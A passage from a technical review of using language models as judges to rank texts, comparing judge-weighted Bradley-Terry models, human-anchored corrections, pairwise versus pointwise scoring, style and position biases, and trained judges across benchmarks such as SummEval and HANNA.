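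The paper also says that BT-sigma rewards internal consistency rather than agreement with the majority, so a consistent minority can gain weight. This seems only partly right, because the condition for sigma_k compares a judge's probabilities with the shared scores. A perfectly consistent judge whose ranking was unrelated to the other judges' rankings would get a large sigma_k and little weight, unless it was confident enough to shift the shared scores towards its own ranking.

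### When the judges share a bias

Qian and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. If most of the judges consistently prefer longer summaries, longer summaries will get higher shared scores, and the judges with the strongest preference for length may get the most weight. As with a single biased judge, the comparisons alone can't reveal the error.

Shared errors are common among these particular models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five of the eight jury members on pairs of chatbot replies with known answers, using two styles of prompt for each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

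effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For n = 10 this gives 3.5. The result cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so any number of judges this similar would be worth at most about five independent ones. Changing the prompt style did not make the errors more independent. Larger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges.

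Reweighting may not recover much of the loss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine mostly larger models decide whether one sentence follows from another, among other tasks. The best single judge matched or beat the majority vote throughout. Even with the correct answers available, standard weighting methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and what independent judges of the same accuracy would achieve. However, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed each of its members on product data, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Shared errors therefore limit the gain from using a jury but do not rule it out. None of these three studies ranked summaries or stories, so the size of the effect on those tasks is unknown.

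### Other judge-aware rankings

Xu, Tan and colleagues published nearly the same model a month before BT-sigma, in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (January 2026). Their gamma_k multiplies the score difference, so it corresponds to 1/sigma_k, and they fit it to verdicts. They prove that the data determine the scores and the gamma_k, up to the choice of zero and scale, as long as the items aren't all equally good, and they derive confidence intervals. In simulations with unequal judges, the intervals from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model missed the true scores more often as comparisons were added, because they kept shrinking around a biased estimate.

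Ten judges ranked 20 chatbots over many prompts, instead of ranking individual texts, on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations in which people chose between two chatbots' replies. The correlation with the human ranking was 97.0 with equal weights and 99.6 with judge weights. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, the correlations were 83.2 with equal weights and 92.1 with judge weights, but the reference ranking came from the weighted model itself, so the comparison favours that model. Larger judges didn't always get larger weights. Qwen2.5-7B had a gamma_k of 1.42, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had 0.05.

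Xu and colleagues caution that gamma_k is not "a measure of objective correctness", and they leave shared biases to later work.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) models each judge's scores as a shared consensus multiplied by that judge's sensitivity, plus a structured disagreement term for the kinds of item the judge favours. In its example, three judges compare a correct but terse piece of code, A, with a polished one that contains a fatal bug, B. The one coding expert prefers A and two generalists prefer B. The pooled probability for A is 0.31, and more comparisons only make the wrong answer look more certain. Adding a single sensitivity parameter per judge doesn't capture the conflict either, because all three judges are equally sensitive to the consensus. The fuller model still puts B first in the consensus,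 but it also shows that one judge disagrees and about what, so someone who knows which judge is the expert can act on it.

They also added a biased source to four datasets, with about as many comparisons as all the original judges together, and measured how much of each method's original ranking survived:

| Dataset | With structured disagreement | One parameter per judge | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
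| UltraFeedback | 62 | −27 | −26 |
| MT-Bench | 23 | −12 | −11 |
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| In-house data | −33 | −33 | −33 |

A parameter like sigma_k gave almost no protection, and the fuller model gave real protection on only one dataset. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that severe coordinated bias can distort the consensus. Their method also needs each judge to compare the same two items many times. Chatbots can be compared again on new prompts, but for two fixed summaries there is only one pair of prompts to give each judge, and repeating them adds no information.

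### Anchoring the judges to human comparisons

If the judges' verdicts can't reveal a shared bias, the information has to come from people. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use old human comparisons to learn how each judge departs from human preferences, and then correct its verdicts on a new chatbot that no person has rated. The log odds that judge k prefers reply i to reply j are

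c_k × (human score of i − human score of j) + bias_k(i) − bias_k(j)

Here c_k is the judge's sensitivity to differences that people care about, and bias_k depends on measurable features of a reply, such as its length or formatting. The ANCHOR method first scores the older chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to human comparisons of them. It holds those scores fixed while it estimates c_k and bias_k from the judge's verdicts on the same chatbots. It then estimates the new chatbot's score from the judges' verdicts alone, and a final correction accounts for errors carried over from the earlier steps.

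Suppose a judge prefers a new reply with a probability of 0.69, or 0.8 in log odds, and past data show that this judge overrates replies of that length by 0.5 in log odds. If c_k is 1, the remaining difference is 0.3, or a probability of 0.57. The correction works even if every judge has the same bias, because it compares each judge with people rather than with the other judges.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena by treating each of 20 chatbots in turn as new. They had 23,284 human comparisons and about 188,000 from ten language models, and used seven of the ten models as judges each time. On average, ANCHOR placed the new chatbot 0.55 ranks from its position in the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. Only 14 of ANCHOR's 20 nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the human score, so the intervals were too narrow or slightly off-centre, although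 the human score is itself an estimate.

Only human comparisons can set the scale of the scores, because doubling all the human scores and halving every c_k would leave the judges' probabilities unchanged. The number of human comparisons therefore limits the precision of most scores, and more verdicts from language models can't make up for a shortage.

The same approach might work for summaries, with human marks on some older summaries as the anchor, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only on chatbots. It would assume that each judge's biases stay the same on new material and depend on features the evaluator has recorded. In simulations where the judges had a length preference that the recorded features didn't capture, the estimated scores stayed in nearly the right order, but new chatbots could be ranked in the wrong place among the old ones.

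## Whether comparing two texts beats scoring each one

Comparing texts in pairs takes more calls to the judge than scoring each one once, so it is worth doing only if it gives a better ranking.

At first the evidence for comparing looked overwhelming. In their 2023 experiments, Liusie and colleagues had each judge mark summaries from 1 to 10, and separately had it compare them. For coherence on SummEval, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 had a Spearman correlation with the human scores of 14.5 from marks and 51.2 from comparisons. ChatGPT, a much larger model, reached 45.1 from marks with a more detailed prompt. The 220-million Flan-T5 failed both ways. (Its figures for the two methods on SummEval are identical, which is probably a copying slip, but it also failed both ways on TopicalChat.)

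### The argument for comparing

The usual argument for comparing texts is based on human raters. Someone choosing between two essays doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means or remember the last essay that received one. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) cites earlier work that found comparisons easier for human raters and more consistent. This is only weak evidence about language models, which process each prompt without memory of earlier ones.

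A stronger argument for comparison is that language models often give very coarse marks. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, asked 12 open models to mark replies to hateful posts. Four of the models gave every reply the lowest mark in 47 of their 48 tests. Identical marks can't produce a ranking, whereas asking a judge to compare two replies pushes it to look for a difference.

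A mark also depends on what the judge takes each number to mean. Liu and colleagues tested whether judges differ from people only in how generously they mark. They compared how often people and the judge gave each mark for coherence, then adjusted the judge's probabilities to match. If people gave a 5 twice as often as the judge, the adjustment doubled the judge's probability of a 5 before rescaling. This reduced the average error on HANNA from 1.62 points to 1.16, but increased it on SummEval from 0.78 to 0.86. Liu and colleagues conclude that judges and people disagree about which texts deserve a 5, and argue that they disagree less when the judge compares texts. The error figures don't show whether comparing reduces disagreement, because they measure how far the judge's marks are from people's, not whether both rank the texts in the same order. For example, a judge that marked every text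 one point too high would have an average error of 1 but still rank the texts perfectly.

Comparing also collects more evidence. Each SummEval summary gets one score but takes part in 30 comparisons, so many of the judge's random errors cancel out. This advantage comes from the number of judgments, so an evaluator could get some of it by averaging many scores for the same summary.

### How much comes from reading probabilities

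In the 2023 experiments, Liusie and colleagues also sampled one answer at a temperature of 1 for scores, but for comparisons they took whichever answer had the higher probability, which involves no randomness.

Sampling a single mark for each text can hide which one the judge prefers. Suppose a judge's probabilities for marks of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 for one summary, and 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25 for another. The average marks are 3.9 and 4.2, so the judge slightly prefers the second summary. But if the evaluator samples one mark for each, the second summary gets the higher mark only 36.5 per cent of the time. The two tie 52.5 per cent of the time, and the first gets the higher mark in the other 11 per cent.

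G-Eval, a scoring method from 2023, avoids this by averaging the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. It also gives the judge detailed instructions for each quality. Liusie and colleagues ran it on the same judges:

| Judge | Coherence, sampled mark | Coherence, G-Eval | Coherence, comparing | All four qualities, sampled mark | All four qualities, G-Eval | All four qualities, comparing |
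|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 770 million | −3.6 | 8.5 | 29.8 | −1.7 | 13.7 | 28.0 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 14.5 | 10.5 | 51.2 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 43.9 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 0.7 | 19.2 | 44.2 | 5.2 | 26.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | 8.6 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 6.8 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | 9.9 | 53.2 | 40.9 | 6.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 |

Most of the apparent benefit of comparing disappears for Llama2-chat when the scoring is done with G-Eval. The 7-billion-parameter model does equally well with either method. The 13-billion-parameter model ranks coherence far better with G-Eval, but still does better on average with comparisons. Flan-T5 still does much better with comparisons, perhaps partly because G-Eval's long instructions take up space in the short input that Flan-T5 accepts.

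G-Eval changes both the prompt and the way of reading the answer. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, separate the two by using G-Eval's prompt with and without the probabilities. They also ran PAIRS-beam, the sorting method from Liu and colleagues. These are the Spearman correlations, averaged over the qualities in each dataset:

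| Judge and dataset | Marks | Marks weighted by probability | PAIRS-beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SummEval | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B, TopicalChat | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B, HANNA | 31 | 33 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, SummEval | 34 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B, TopicalChat | 35 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B, HANNA | 25 | 38 | 30 |

Using the probabilities to weight the scores helped in five of the six rows, by 2 to 13 points. The weighted scores beat PAIRS-beam in three rows and lost in the other three. However, in 2024 experiments by Liusie and colleagues, PAIRS-beam usually did worse than another comparison method, soft Bradley-Terry fitted to random pairs.

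Sampling answers lowers the correlation for comparisons too. Lawrence and colleagues had a judge compare each SummEval summary with five fixed reference summaries. With one sampled answer per comparison, the correlation was 9.4, about as low as for the sampled marks in the 2023 experiments. It rose to 21.2 with 10 samples, 30.9 with 100 and 36.4 with 1,000. Reading the probabilities directly gave 37.4. The gap between 14.5 and 51.2 therefore exaggerates the benefit of comparing, because only the marks came from a single random draw.

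Flan-T5's results with GPTScore also support this. GPTScore scores one summary at a time, using the probability the model assigns to it given the article and an instruction. With this method, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 averages 41.8 on SummEval, close to the 43.9 it gets from 240 comparisons per article. So the model's poor marks don't mean it has to see a second summary to judge the first. GPTScore is less dependable on other material, averaging only 18 on HANNA in the tests by Lawrence and colleagues.

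Probabilities don't explain the whole gain, however. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models on 358 pairs of ordinary chat replies from RewardBench. All four picked the preferred reply more often by comparing the pair than by giving each reply a weighted mark, with gains of 3.6 to 12.3 percentage points. Marks and comparisons also aren't quite interchangeable. In Fathullah and Gales's experiments, adding marks to a full set of comparisons raised Flan-T5's correlation by about a point.

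Comparing can also do worse when the task is too hard for the judge. On WebNLG, where the judge must check a text against structured facts, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 38.5 for meaning with sampled marks and 12.8 with comparisons. This was one of the tests in which it nearly always chose the first text. The 11-billion-parameter version, which could do the task, scored 20.8 with marks and 52.4 with comparisons.

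### When the worse text looks better

Jeong and colleagues argue that seeing two texts together draws a judge's attention to surface differences. They compare this to choosing between two job candidates, where the more fluent speaker can win even when the other has better technical skills.

They tested this on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one reply follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't. In one pair, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct reply describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists many uses of AI in different fields. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose correctly:

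| Judge | Adversarial, marks | Adversarial, comparing | Ordinary chat, marks | Ordinary chat, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.5 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Comparing led GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose the trap more often than not, putting it below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The drop in accuracy is much smaller for the stronger models. Among small judges, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 fell from 48.9 per cent with marks to 39.2 per cent with comparisons. The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B is unclear because the paper gives two figures for its comparisons, 48.6 per cent and 61.4 per cent, the second of which is the same as its result from marks.

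The judges often identified the fault but chose the faulty reply anyway. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave for wrong choices, and found that 64 correctly described the fault in the reply it preferred. Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge assess each reply separately, then compare the two with both assessments in the prompt. This raised Prometheus 2's accuracy to 48.6 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's to 70.8. The evaluator can reuse a text's assessment in all its comparisons, so the extra writing grows with the number of texts, not pairs. PrePair slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary MT-Bench replies for two of the four models tested there.

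Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how easily style changes a verdict. They took pairs of MT-Bench replies, told a model to rewrite the losing reply to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering without changing any facts, and had the pair judged again. On average, the rewritten reply became the winner in about 35 per cent of direct comparisons, but in only 9 per cent when the judge scored each reply separately. Qwen2.5 at 3 billion parameters was typical, with 38 per cent and 10 per cent. A bigger model didn't help. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 changed its verdict in 38 per cent of comparisons, compared with 33 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

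These rates probably overstate how much comparing harms accuracy. Some MT-Bench pairs are close, so even a neutral rewrite would change some verdicts, and a more assertive answer may sometimes be better. Scores can also look stable because they are coarse. When Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of equal quality, 85 to 93 per cent of the pairs got identical scores. Identical scores are correct for equal replies, but a judge that gave every reply a 6 would also produce them.

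A further experiment partly resolves this doubt. Tripathi and colleagues made replies more assertive only if they broke one, two or three formatting rules that a program could check. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still reliably recognised the better reply when they marked each one separately, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they compared replies, especially when the worse reply broke only one or two rules. So these large judges' marks were sensitive to quality and fairly insensitive to tone. The experiment doesn't show whether small judges' marks are as good.

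How much this matters depends on where the texts come from. The systems behind SummEval and HANNA weren't designed to please a language model, so their texts are more like the ordinary chat replies, on which comparing did better. The risk grows when an evaluator uses the judge's preferences to train a text generator, or publishes a leaderboard that developers want to climb. When Tripathi and colleagues made the replies of the three lowest-ranked MT-Bench chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and less in one based on scores.

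### Rankings without an absolute standard

A ranking can't show whether its best text is good enough to publish or how many marks a student should get. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists grading against a rubric and giving feedback to students among the uses that need absolute judgments. Its task is to mark a single mathematics solution against a reference answer, giving partial credit when steps are missing.

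One way to supply a standard is to add human-scored texts to the pool. If a new summary ranks between a text scored 3 and one scored 4, the evaluator can place it between those scores on the human scale. This requires human scores for some comparable texts.

Lawrence and colleagues avoid human marks by having a language model write the reference points. For each article and quality, the model writes the worst summary it can and the best, then fills in three of intermediate quality, which gives references at levels 1 to 5. The judge then compares each real summary with the five references and answers "Better", "Worse" or "Similar". The score is

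score = sum over i from 1 to 5 of i × (probability of "Better" − probability of "Worse")

where both probabilities are for the comparison with the level-i reference. A summary that clearly beats the first three references and clearly loses to the other two scores 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 − 5 = −3. If it beat the fourth reference as well, it would score 5. Every real summary takes the same place in the prompt, so a constant position bias should hardly affect their order.

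With Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, the method scored 37 on SummEval, 46 on TopicalChat and 43 on HANNA. It beat weighted marks on all three datasets and PAIRS-beam on all but TopicalChat. With Mistral, it scored 30, 30 and 34, and weighted marks tied with it on TopicalChat. The gains in the paper's abstract combine Mistral's result on SummEval with Llama 3's results on the other two datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the method scored 45 on SummEval, against 32 from marks. Qian and colleagues got almost the same result, 45.3, from the same model with a different prompt, using the complete set of comparisons and soft Bradley-Terry.

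These results show that the method ranks texts well, but not that its scores can be held to a fixed standard. Lawrence and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each input, which tests only the order of texts written for the same article. A fixed threshold would work only if a level-3 reference were equally good for every article and matched what people mean by a 3. If the language model couldn't write a truly bad summary, for example, the bottom of the scale would be too high. A more relevant test would measure how often the scores put summaries of different articles on the correct side of a pass mark set by people.

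The synthetic-reference method needs five calls per summary, or 80 per SummEval article, plus the calls that write the references. Random comparisons need fewer calls, since three per summary on SummEval and five per story on HANNA were nearly enough for soft Bradley-Terry. Comparing therefore needs about three to five times as many calls as scoring each text once, whereas a complete set of comparisons for SummEval needs 15 times as many. Each call also takes somewhat more compute because the prompt contains two texts. Synthetic references, however, let the evaluator score a new summary later without comparing it with earlier ones.

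### Counterspeech and Romanian answers

The study by Alali and colleagues is a useful check because both methods gave only hard answers. They had 12 open models judge counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful posts) for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. To make marks comparable with direct comparisons, they turned each model's marks into verdicts. The reply with the better mark won, and equal marks counted as a tie. They used the same rule to derive the correct verdicts from experts' marks.

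They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Over 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality, neither method did significantly better, whether the paired replies answered the same post (p = 0.073) or different posts (p = 0.188). Some judges did much better with scores. On coherence, for replies to the same post, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a kappa of 0.353 from scores and 0.245 from comparisons, and the 7-billion-parameter version had 0.305 and 0.192. However, agreement was low throughout, and near zero for suitability.

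The correct verdicts came from experts' marks on a coarse scale, which may have favored the models' marks over their comparisons. The experts' scale made half of the coherence pairs ties, and marks on another coarse scale can easily reproduce ties. On the other hand, the many models that gave every reply the same mark got a kappa of zero. A model that always writes "1" may still give higher marks more probability for some replies than for others, so weighting the marks by probability might have improved the results of some of these models.

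Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested much larger judges, from Google's Gemini family, in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*. The judges assessed answers to questions about Romanian government documents, using 100 pairs that each contained a good answer and a deliberately flawed one. On relevance to the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human choice on 90 per cent of pairs when it compared the two answers and 83 per cent when it scored each one. Gemini 3 Pro agreed on 80 per cent when comparing and 83 per cent when scoring. With only 100 pairs, differences of this size could be due to chance.

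A third method worked best for faithfulness, which means whether the documents support the answer. The judge split each answer into single statements and checked them one by one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 96 per cent agreement this way, compared with 86 per cent when scoring answers and 85 per cent when comparing them. Consistency on SummEval is a similar quality, so checking statements may suit it better than scoring or comparing summaries. It would also take more work, and a small judge might not do it as well as Gemini.

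### Larger and newer judges

An evaluator with more computation available can also use a larger judge. When Fathullah and Gales ranked SummEval using every comparison, Qwen2.5's average correlation was 46.1 at 3 billion parameters, 47.1 at 7 billion and 52.0 at 14 billion. Moving from 3 to 7 billion helps very little, but moving to 14 billion looks more worthwhile.

The larger model may not even need more computation. Computation per call is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the 14-billion-parameter model could make about 51 comparisons with the computation the 3-billion one uses for 240. In the 2024 experiments, four of the five judges kept at least 94 per cent of their full correlation when using only 48 random comparisons. If the larger Qwen2.5 did the same, it would score about 49, still ahead of the smaller model's 46.1. The remaining obstacle would be the memory the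 larger model needs.

Newer models also perform better at the same size, as Qwen2.5 does compared with Flan-T5. In the original *G-Eval* paper (2023), GPT-4 averaged 51.4 on SummEval by scoring each summary separately. A 14-billion-parameter model running on an evaluator's own machine can now match that by comparing summaries.

Size is a less reliable guide across different families of models. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models compare arguments on 20 debate topics and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to their verdicts. These are the Spearman correlations with the human ranking when the prompt contained no examples:

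| Family | Smaller model | Correlation | Larger model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 32.6 | 72 billion | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 26.3 | 70 billion | 44.1 |
| Command R | 7 billion | 36.3 | 104 billion | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | −3.2 | 32 billion | 37.7 |
| Mixtral | 8×7 billion | 17.2 | 8×22 billion | 22.7 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 23.2 | 22 billion | −9.4 |

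The largest Command R model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest but ranks arguments no better. The 22-billion-parameter Mistral and the smaller OLMo 2 chose the second argument too often, so their near-zero scores may reflect position bias more than an inability to judge arguments. The 70-billion-parameter Llama achieved the highest score, 47.7, with three worked examples in the prompt. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so errors in the human ranking probably lower all the scores.

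Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.493 between the best model and people, which they describe as moderate agreement. Random answers get 0.286 in the same table, whereas an ordinary kappa would be close to zero, so the 0.493 isn't comparable with kappas in other studies. The percentages are easier to interpret. The best model gave the same verdict as the crowd worker on 52.9 per cent of pairs, and always answering "A" would have matched on about 47 per cent.

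### Training a judge on human scores

All these judges worked from a prompt alone. An evaluator who already has human scores can instead train a small model on them, most obviously to predict the score of a single text. Liusie and colleagues include such a model in their podcast results, a Longformer (designed for long documents) trained on human marks for other episodes. It scored 89.6 between systems but only 19.6 within episodes. Llama2-chat at 13 billion parameters, with no training on podcast marks, scored 45.5 within episodes by comparing texts.

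UniEval shows that such training can transfer poorly to other kinds of text. It is a version of T5 trained on artificial examples to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality, and it scores one text at a time. It averages 47 to 48 on SummEval, ahead of every comparative judge in the 2023 experiments, but only 22.8 within episodes on podcasts, which differ from its training material.

Human scores can instead be used to train a comparative judge. The simplest method labels the text with the higher score as the winner, but this teaches the judge to be equally confident about a pair scored 4.3 and 4.0 and a pair scored 4.3 and 1.0. In *Finetuning LLMs for Comparative Assessment Tasks*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) replace these hard labels with target probabilities, which can be near 0.5 for a small gap in human scores and near 1 for a large one. They report better rankings than earlier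 methods, including when the judge makes only some of the comparisons. This training directly addresses a weakness of several untrained judges, whose probabilities don't match the size of the differences people see. It requires human scores for the quality being judged, and the judge may also learn the raters' biases.

Training on comparisons can improve a judge that only scores single texts. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a method that turns a scoring judge's training examples into pairs and trains the judge on both forms together. The judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts each possible label equally, rose from 87.9 to 90.4. Training one model on scores and another on pairs, then merging the two, did worse on all six criteria tested. The trained judge still reads one text at a time, so the comparisons add work only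 during training.
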